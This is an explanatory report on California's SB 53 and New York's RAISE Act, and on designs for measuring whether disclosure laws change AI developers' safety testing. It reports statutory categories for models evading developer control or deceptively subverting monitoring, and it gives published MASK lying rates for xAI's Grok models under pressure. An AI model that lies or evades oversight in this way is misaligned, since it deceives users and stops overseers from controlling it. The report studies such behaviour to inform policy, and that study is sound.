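# Disclosure-only AI safety laws and whether transparency changes developers' safety methods

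## What the California and New York laws require

Disclosure-only AI safety laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The companies still choose their own safety methods. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, describes California as the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

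Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). He had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. New York enacted a first version of its law in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, narrower version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

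The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already begun to write and publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave the public enough information. The RAISE text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S. 8828 contains nearly the same finding. Both legislatures therefore knew they were requiring all large developers to do what some already did voluntarily. Supporters expect this requirement to change how developers test and safeguard their models, while critics suspect that it only makes developers document what they were already doing.

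### The models and companies the laws cover

An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights during training, and they determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Both statutes start from the *foundation model*, which is trained on broad data, produces a general range of outputs and can adapt to many tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

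The count covers the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes to an earlier model. A developer can therefore cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it.

A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Buying access to another company's model does not make a business a frontier developer. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not count as large. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report, gives OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and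 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as its two examples of companies that must register in New York.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the two laws concerns one class of harm. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with its model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

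- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a chatbot that harmed a thousand users one at a time, because no single incident would reach the casualty threshold. On a plain reading, they also exclude a ruinous cyberattack in which a human hacker supervised the model throughout. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The statutes also exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

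The definition sets numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe, but neither statute gives a figure for how likely one must be before the risk is "material", or for how much identified risk a developer may accept. The developer initially makes both judgments.

### SB 53, duty by duty

The central duty falls on large frontier developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a *frontier AI framework*, a document that sets out its technical and organizational protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

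1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting thresholds, and assessing models against them, to find capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess both the risks and the mitigations;
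6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a changed model counts as substantially modified;
7. securing unreleased weights against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

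The legislature settled on the weak verb "approaches" while revising SB 53. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes an earlier version that required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", a phrase the enacted text omits.

A frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A large developer that invited no outside evaluators can meet that requirement by saying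 so. Many developers already publish a system card, a long document on a model's tests and safeguards, which can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. Internal use does not count, so a developer could run a powerful model in-house for months before it owed the public a transparency report on it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. An earlier version of the bill required developers to disclose such assessments publicly, and a California State Assembly analysis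 lists the switch to confidential summaries among the late changes.

Frontier developers of any size must also report *critical safety incidents* to the same office. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
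- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

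SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The list of protected recipients does not include journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported each month on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. An employee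 who sues over retaliation must show that the protected activity was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", set a standard for the justification or require an official to approve the change. Read literally, the rule also lets a company change its practice up to 30 days before telling the public, and the text does not settle which version binds the company in the meantime.

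Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about their compliance with their frameworks. These bans don't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

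Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law but owe no civil penalty under it. Large developers can be sued for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with their own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

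### The RAISE Act beside SB 53

New York's 2026 amendments replaced the 2025 article with text that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The two laws differ mostly in which office receives the information, how quickly it receives it, and what it may do next.

| Provision | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Identical |
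| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Same | Identical |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion, single incident, listed causes | Same | Identical |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds | Same | Identical |
| Framework | Ten topics; how the developer "approaches" them | Same ten topics; "in detail", how the developer "handles" them | Same list, stricter wording in New York |
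| Transparency report | Basic facts from all, risk summaries from large developers | Same | Identical contents |
| Framework changes | Yearly review; 30 days to publish and justify a material change | Same | Identical |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a schedule the state office agrees to | Different |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Different |
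| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Identical |
| Whistleblower chapter | Yes | No | Different |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Different |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Different |
| Rulemaking | Power to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | The same, plus general power to implement the Act and consider further reporting duties | Different |
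| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Different |
| State's first annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | Different |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Different |

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The reports are the same in substance, but New York requires developers to describe their approach "in detail" in their frameworks, and California does not. A company that wrote one sentence on each topic could argue in California that it had described its approach, but would have a harder time arguing this in New York.

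California's and New York's reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is still investigating might argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. The 24-hour warning to the police or another authority does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a news report that draws on the state's guidance.

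New York's new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January 2027. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. Under current guidance from the Department of Financial Services, summaries of internal-use assessments are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*.

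New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Infobae reported that a new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The Act does not provide for that review or give DIGIT or the center power to reject a framework as too weak.

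Both laws could face federal opposition. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the California and New York statutes as possible prime targets.

### Publishing, keeping promises and meeting a standard

A disclosure-only law requires developers to publish or report information about safety without prescribing which safety methods they use or what level of risk is acceptable. The name is slightly misleading for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a developer can break either law without withholding any information. The laws require a developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes.

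When a law requires companies to publish information, the state can punish them for failing to publish it or for lying. SB 53's transparency report requirement works this way, so a company that reports poor test results and releases the model anyway has complied with it.

The state can also punish a company for not following its own published framework, though the company chooses what the framework promises. If the framework commits the company to outside testing before every release and the company skips a test, the Attorney General can sue, even if the company openly admits skipping it.

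When a law sets a standard, the state can punish conduct that falls below it, whatever the company has published. The RAISE bill that New York's Senate passed in 2025 would have set such a standard by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025). The final Act has no such prohibition.

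SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish safety information and keep the commitments they publish. Both laws are still disclosure-only, because neither sets a standard for safety methods or for risk. California's anonymous reporting channel comes closest to an exception, since every large developer must have one even if its framework doesn't mention it. The channel may well help a company find dangers, but it governs how employees raise concerns and leaves the company to decide how to test and safeguard its models.

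A hypothetical weak framework illustrates the limits of what the laws require. Suppose a large developer's framework covers all ten topics but treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a working pathogen with no human help. Two employees test each model for an afternoon, and the chief executive decides what to do if a model crosses the threshold. The framework says the company will consult outside evaluators "where useful", and the company has not yet judged them useful. The company publishes all this, follows it exactly and reports the results truthfully.

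Suppose a company's framework promises only an afternoon of testing, and the company does that testing. Under a law that set a standard, a prosecutor could argue that this was inadequate. SB 53 sets no such standard, and a charge that the company violated its own framework would fail because it kept its promises. A charge of false statements would also fail unless the company claimed that its testing was thorough.

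A framework that ruled out any mitigation or any outside assessment might not count as "compliant" under California's law. The statute requires a description of how the developer applies mitigations and uses third parties, which arguably presupposes that it does both. Even if a court agreed, the developer could probably fix the defect with one mitigation and one consultant, because the law doesn't set a minimum for either. New York's "in detail" requirement would make a developer that tests for one afternoon describe that testing more fully, but wouldn't require it to test for longer.

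If a rival promised six weeks of testing by outside experts and stopped after five, it would break the law despite having tested far more carefully than the first company. Supporters can fairly reply that the first company's weak framework is now public, so customers, researchers and journalists can compare it with the rival's. They can add that both statutes preserve existing duties and remedies, so a company that complies with a poor framework can still face, for example, a negligence claim.

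In New York, DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the Act, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly require companies to report how many hours they spent testing each model. A rule setting a minimum number of hours would be much harder to defend, because the additional duties described in the Act all concern information.

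## What counts as a change in safety methods and how to detect one

Suppose New York required every large developer to publish its testing hours, and the published hours then rose. The companies might be testing longer because of the rule, or because their newest models were more dangerous. They might also be counting hours they had not counted before. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of change and some estimate of what the companies would have done without the rule.

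### Four levels of change

A safety method is a technique for finding or reducing risk, such as a test for dangerous capabilities, a test of a safeguard, or monitoring of how a company uses its own models. A developer's methods can change at four levels:

- *Text* is the wording of the developer's documents.
- *Policy* is what the developer has decided to do, whether or not it has published the decision.
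- *Practice* is what its staff do when they build, test and release a model.
- *Result* is whether the risk of harm falls.

Outsiders can read what a developer publishes about safety, but they mostly have to infer its policy and practice from that text. Results are even harder to assess because catastrophes are rare, so researchers must rely on a proxy, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request.

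A change at one level may not reach the next. One example is the history of a test at xAI, the company headed by Elon Musk that makes the Grok models. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, called MASK, to measure whether a language model lies. The tester gives the model a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to learn what the model believes. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them. The researchers found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

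xAI named MASK in February 2025, shortly before the paper came out, in xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025). At that stage only the text had changed. The company listed MASK among tests it "may use" and left the passing score as a placeholder, with a lying rate below 50% as an example. It also listed tests of a model's "utility functions", meaning what the model cares about, including whether it values power.

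The change became policy on 20 August 2025, when xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK a criterion for deploying a model. xAI dropped the draft's utility-function tests from its list of benchmarks, so they never became policy.

Practice changed too. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, reported that Grok 4 lied on 43% of the MASK questions. Staff had therefore run the test, but it is doubtful that the result affected any decision. Grok 4 was already on the market in July, when Fortune (2025) criticized xAI for releasing it without publishing any safety testing. If the company applied a MASK criterion before that release, it did so privately.

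The result level shows no improvement over the following months. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave rates of 49% and 46% for the two versions of the next model. Both were worse than Grok 4's rate, but both passed. It is unclear how much a better score would matter for catastrophic risk. xAI argues that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, replied that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

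In 2026 the levels diverged in the opposite direction. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a 27% rate on a modified MASK, but only for the single-agent version. xAI gave no figure for the multi-agent version because the test has to override instructions that the sub-agents need. In June, xAI issued a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), whose passage on loss of control names no test and sets no number. xAI kept testing anyway. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role, and describes the figure as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a rate of 1.90% for the next model.

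A researcher who read only xAI's frameworks would conclude that the company had abandoned the test, but its model cards show that xAI kept using it. The model cards also show a large drop in lying, though an unknown part of that drop comes from the new grading.

### What would have happened anyway

The *counterfactual* is what developers would have done had the law not passed. The effect of a law on a developer is the difference between two quantities:

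effect = (what the developer does under the law) − (what it would have done without the law)

Observing that developers "now do X" shows only what they do under the law. Nobody can observe what they would have done without it, so every research design is a way of estimating that.

xAI's use of MASK shows how misleading the first quantity can be on its own. At the end of December 2025 the company published xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it described as complying with SB 53 and which repeats the MASK criterion word for word from August. Someone who looked at xAI in January 2026 would have found a large developer, newly subject to a disclosure law, with a published honesty test and a numerical threshold. But xAI had adopted both before Governor Newsom signed the bill. It had other reasons to act, including commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and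 the bad press of July.

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, over half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Several developers also added sections on manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves during 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Continued growth in these frameworks in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the law had an effect, unless the growth was larger than the existing trend predicts.

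A law could also have an effect by stopping a company from dropping a test, even though nothing visible would change. Companies drop tests, as xAI's June framework suggests, and a study that looks only for new methods would miss a law's effect in preventing this.

### Comparing frameworks before and after

The simplest design is to compare a developer's documents from before and after the law. xAI's August and December 2025 frameworks make a good pair because the company wrote the December one to comply with SB 53.

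In August, xAI said it focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it switched to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, and quoted the statute in a footnote. The law almost certainly caused that change. xAI also described its information security in more detail. The August version refers to "appropriate" standards, and the December version adds encryption of model weights, access controls based on staff roles and real-time monitoring. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure weights, so the law probably prompted the added text. But it may not have changed xAI's security, since the company could have been encrypting its weights for years.

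A before-and-after comparison can identify a change in text and sometimes attribute the change to the law, when the new wording copies the statute. It can't show whether practice changed or what the developer would have written without the law.

Scoring many frameworks on a common scale makes the comparison more systematic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers against 65 criteria, and a team could repeat the exercise each year. The scores would still measure only the frameworks' text, so a company could raise its score by describing its existing procedures at greater length.

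### Comparing covered and uncovered developers

*Difference-in-differences* estimates the counterfactual from a group that the law does not cover. The researcher takes the change over time in the covered group and subtracts the change in the uncovered group:

estimated effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

If covered developers went from 10 safety methods to 16 on average, and uncovered developers from 4 to 7, the estimated effect of the law would be 6 − 3 = 3 methods. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on the *parallel trends* assumption that covered developers would also have added 3 methods on average if the law had never passed.

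Comparing companies covered by SB 53 with other companies assumes that both groups would have added safety methods at the same rate without the law, which is hard to defend. SB 53 covers the companies with the most computing power and revenue, and those companies have the most dangerous models to test. They would probably have added methods faster even without the law, so the comparison would probably overestimate its effect.

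It is also hard to find an uncovered group. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42 look like the best candidates, but whether the law covers them depends on training runs and revenues that outsiders may not be able to check. Such companies may also copy the larger ones or hire their staff. If the law changed OpenAI's methods and Cohere then borrowed them, subtracting Cohere's change from OpenAI's would remove part of the law's effect.

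Disclosure laws also change what researchers can see. Covered developers must publish transparency reports, while uncovered developers don't have to. If a study counts the methods described in published reports, covered developers will appear to adopt more of them even if their practices haven't changed.

### Using the different dates of state laws

When some states adopt a policy earlier than others, economists often use the late adopters as a comparison until their own laws begin. The staggered dates of AI safety laws seem to allow the same comparison. SB 53 took effect a year before the RAISE Act, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares bills that other states have considered.

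Comparisons between states offer little, because the same companies are subject to both laws. A developer trains and tests a model once and then releases it in every state, so during 2026 there was no New York version of OpenAI, unaffected by a disclosure law, to compare with a California version. A dataset with a row for each state would repeat the same safety practices 50 times, making the results look more precise than they are.

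The gap between the dates can help answer the narrower question of whether New York's "in detail" requirement changes how developers describe their methods. If all large developers began describing their methods in more detail in early 2027, the requirement would be a plausible cause, though this would be another before-and-after comparison with no control group. Outcomes that differ between states, such as the number of incident reports each office receives, suit the design better, but they provide little evidence about testing.

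### Timing how quickly methods spread

If disclosure moves methods from research into practice faster, the time between a method's publication and its first appearance in a developer's system card should shrink. The table shows this lag, calculated from public documents, for six evaluations that xAI has used.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Published | First in an xAI card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
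| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons | March 2024 | August 2025 | 17 months |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| AgentHarm | Willingness to carry out malicious tasks | October 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
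| Petri 2.0 | Misbehavior in simulated scenarios | 2026 | April 2026 | Under 14 weeks |

The lags shrink steadily, and the shortest is for the only evaluation that appeared after SB 53 took effect, but neither fact is good evidence that the law worked. The first five lags all end on the day in August 2025 when xAI published its first model card, so they reflect when the company started reporting. xAI may have run WMDP a year earlier.

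The figure for Petri 2.0 has a different flaw. By April 2026, no method published that year could have a lag longer than about three months, and methods that will take two years to reach a system card are not in the table yet. This problem, called *truncation*, makes recent adoption look fast in any dataset that includes only adopted methods. The remedy is to start with a list of published methods, including those that nobody has adopted, and calculate the share that a developer used within a fixed time after publication.

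A lag study with that correction can show whether adoption has sped up, but not why. It also can't distinguish a method that influenced a release from one that was only listed in a table.

### Evidence from inside companies

Interviews can provide direct evidence of policy and practice. A researcher might ask the head of a testing team when the team first ran an evaluation, who proposed it, and whether the team would have run it if the lawyers had said nothing. But people misremember, and their interests can bias their answers. An engineer may prefer to credit scientific reasons rather than the legal department, and a lobbyist opposing the next bill may exaggerate what the last one cost.

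*Process tracing* checks such accounts against dated records of a decision. The researcher looks for evidence that would be likely if the law caused the change and unlikely if it did not. An email from November 2025 in which lawyers tell the testing team to hire outside evaluators because SB 53 lists them would support an effect. A signed contract with those evaluators from May 2025 would count heavily against one. This method can establish cause in a single company better than any statistical comparison, but the finding may not hold for other companies. Companies also choose which researchers get access.

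Documents from lawsuits and whistleblowers are useful because nobody wrote them for researchers. They can show that staff skipped a test the company had promised in its framework. But they come mostly from companies where something went wrong, so they can't show how common the failure is, and much of the material may never become public. SB 53 protects employees who go to the Attorney General, but it does not give researchers access to their evidence.

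### The small-numbers problem

The small number of developers limits any statistical comparison between them. If three covered developers adopted 6, 4 and 3 new methods after the law, and five uncovered developers adopted 5, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the averages would be 4.3 and 1.8, a gap of about 2.5.

A *permutation test* asks how often a gap that large would arise if the law had done nothing. In that case each developer would have adopted the same number of methods whichever group it was in, so the labels "covered" and "uncovered" are interchangeable. The researcher reassigns the labels in every possible way and recalculates the gap each time. There are 56 ways to choose three developers from eight:

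(8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56

Four of the 56 assignments, including the real one, give a gap of 2.5 or more. The *p-value*, the share of assignments with a gap at least as large as the real one, is 4/56, or about 0.07. The covered developers adopted more than twice as many methods on average, but the result misses the conventional threshold of 0.05 because one uncovered developer adopted 5 new methods.

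If every covered developer had beaten every uncovered one, the one-sided p-value would be 1/56, about 0.018, which is the smallest possible. Only the two most extreme assignments can get below 0.05, since 3/56 is about 0.054. With five developers in each group there are 252 assignments, so the smallest p-value is 1/252, about 0.004, and the twelve most extreme assignments fall below 0.05. A two-sided test, which *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) uses to compare state policies, would double that minimum to 2/252, because swapping two equal groups gives an equal gap in the opposite direction.

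Even if a team codes hundreds of commitments, the number of developers still limits what a statistical test can detect, because commitments written by one company tend to change together. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) had 710 coded commitments, but its comparison of three framework revisions with five others used a test with 56 possible assignments.

Statisticians have found ways to get more out of small samples, each at a price:

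- Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, developed a test that performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. A *cluster* is a set of related observations, which here means one developer and everything measured about it. The method is meant for large clusters, and a company with two framework versions is a small one.
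- Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, allows for clusters that vary by very different amounts, which suits AI developers better. It needs at least four treated clusters and a similar number of controls.
- *Which Policy Works, and Where?* smooths the p-value when there are fewer than 99 possible assignments, so that it reflects the size of the gaps as well as their order. This makes the p-value less coarse without adding any developers.
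- *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) shuffles the "before" and "after" labels too, which creates many more permutations. For AI developers this would be a mistake, because it treats 2025 and 2026 as interchangeable, and safety testing was already growing.

SB 53 selects developers by size, so they were not assigned to the two groups at random. Permutation tests work poorly when treated clusters are systematically larger than the others, according to the guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), so a tiny p-value might show only that large companies changed more than small ones. A large p-value is more informative. If the data could not rule out chance even if assignment had been random, they contain no strong evidence of an effect unless the researcher adds other strong assumptions, a point that *What's Trending in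 Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) makes about permutation tests generally.

### Other causes of the same changes

A *confounder* is something other than the law that could produce the change a study attributes to the law. A study of SB 53's effects faces at least four serious ones.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to keep a safety and security framework, so a developer may revise one document to comply with both the code and California's SB 53. METR (2025) drew mainly on the code for its model framework, which it published for developers to adapt. xAI's June 2026 framework cites the code for its terminology and its four main kinds of risk. Some changes that followed SB 53 therefore originated in the EU code.

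Serious security incidents involving developers' own AI systems in 2026 gave companies reason to tighten their testing and monitoring, whatever the statutes required. Because the incidents happened in SB 53's first year, comparing 2025 with 2026 would make their effects look like the law's.

Developers add safeguards when models become able to do more harm. In December 2025, xAI said its models were weaker at hacking than human professionals and that it relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent their misuse in cyberattacks. By June 2026, it described frontier models as able to give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters, monitoring, hacking benchmarks and tests of whether its safeguards could be bypassed. The new methods appeared after SB 53 took effect, but the models had changed too, so the timing alone doesn't show that the law led xAI to add them.

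Companies prepare for laws before they take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* records that deliberation on SB 53 began on 7 January 2025 and that the Legislature adopted the bill on 13 September, more than three months before it took effect. xAI dated its compliance framework 30 December 2025. A study that treated everything through 31 December as "before" would put the law's clearest textual effect in the wrong period and underestimate the law's impact.

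Federal opposition could also make the estimate too low. A developer that expected the courts or Congress to strike down the state laws would have less reason to change its safety methods, so a weak effect in 2026 might reflect that expectation.

### A study that could begin in January 2027

A useful study would measure practice, allow for truncation and decide in advance what would count as failure. In January 2027, the researchers would finalize a list of safety methods published by people outside the major developers, some between July 2023 and June 2024 and the rest in 2026. Each developer would have twelve months from a method's publication to adopt it. The windows for the earlier methods would close by mid-2025, before the governor signed SB 53, and those for the later methods by the end of 2027.

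Half of the methods would address catastrophic risks as the statutes define them, for example by testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or evades oversight. The other half would address harms outside that definition, such as political bias or poor handling of users in a mental health crisis.

The outcome variable would be the share of listed methods that a developer ran on a model before releasing it, within the twelve months. To avoid mistaking more reporting for more testing, the researchers would date each use from records that the disclosure laws do not affect. These could include access logs kept by the method's creators, contracts with outside evaluators and confidential interviews. The researchers would not treat a method's absence from a system card as proof that the developer hadn't used it.

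The researchers would compare five large frontier developers with five developers below the statutory thresholds. For each developer, they would take the change in adoption of catastrophic-risk methods and subtract the change in adoption of other methods, to remove the effect of general growth in the company's testing budget. A company that went from 20% to 50% on catastrophic-risk methods and from 20% to 30% on other methods would score 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. The researchers would then compare the two groups' average scores and run the permutation test over the 252 assignments.

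They would also need to specify beforehand the smallest effect that would matter, perhaps 15 points. They could then subtract 15 points from each covered developer's score and run the test again. If the covered developers now scored significantly lower than the uncovered ones, the data would be inconsistent with an effect that large. Combined with an original estimate near zero, that result would count against the claim that disclosure laws get developers to put safety methods into practice. A small estimate that was still compatible with 15 points would be inconclusive, which is a likely outcome with ten developers.

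A large positive estimate would need checking as well. Incidents and rising capabilities push companies toward the same catastrophic-risk methods that the laws emphasize, and probably push the largest companies hardest, so neither subtraction fully removes their influence. The researchers would have to find out what led companies to adopt each method. If dated records showed that most of the covered developers' new methods began with the EU code or in response to an incident, that would also count against an effect of the state laws. The study could not separate the effect of California's law from that of New York's, because both would apply to the same companies throughout 2027.

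## What disclosure laws changed in other fields

Such a study could not produce results before 2028. But governments have required other industries to disclose information for decades, and economists have measured how some of those rules affected pollution, injuries and illness. Several found improvements. Corporate climate-risk reports, which most closely resemble AI safety frameworks, have one of the weaker records.

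### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe disclosure as an "action cycle" with six steps:

1. The government creates a disclosure rule.
2. Companies publish new information.
3. Users, such as customers or investors, notice the information and weigh it.
4. Users change what they do.
5. Companies notice the change and work out the reason for it.
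6. Companies change their own conduct.

Los Angeles County requires restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. When diners avoid a restaurant with a C, the owner sees revenue fall, attributes the drop to the grade, and has the staff clean the kitchen.

The cycle can fail at any step. Rules that made employers label hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little say over conditions. A carmaker that loses buyers over a poor rollover rating may need three or four years to redesign the car. Information also has to reach people when they are choosing, in a form they can use quickly, such as a grade in a restaurant window rather than a file in a county office.

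Fung and colleagues say a rule has *effects* when people change what they do in response, but is *effective* only if those changes serve its purpose. If shoppers used nutrition labels to choose cookies that were low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels would have an effect without serving their purpose of lowering the risk of heart disease. If SB 53 led an AI developer to double the length of its framework, the law would have an effect but might not be effective.

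Companies can respond to a disclosure law before users of the information do. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before the public saw the first figures, because managers could guess how the figures would look. A disclosure law can also help people inside a company who want changes. A safety officer who has argued for a change without success can point to the coming disclosure and try again.

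Fung and colleagues rated the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 highly effective, and it depended on more than public opinion. The act made American banks publish their lending by census tract, and later by race, gender and income. Community groups used the figures to shame individual banks, and regulators considered them when a bank asked permission to merge, so a bank with bad figures could lose a merger it wanted.

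Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined a wider range of eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who need it.

### The case against mandated disclosure

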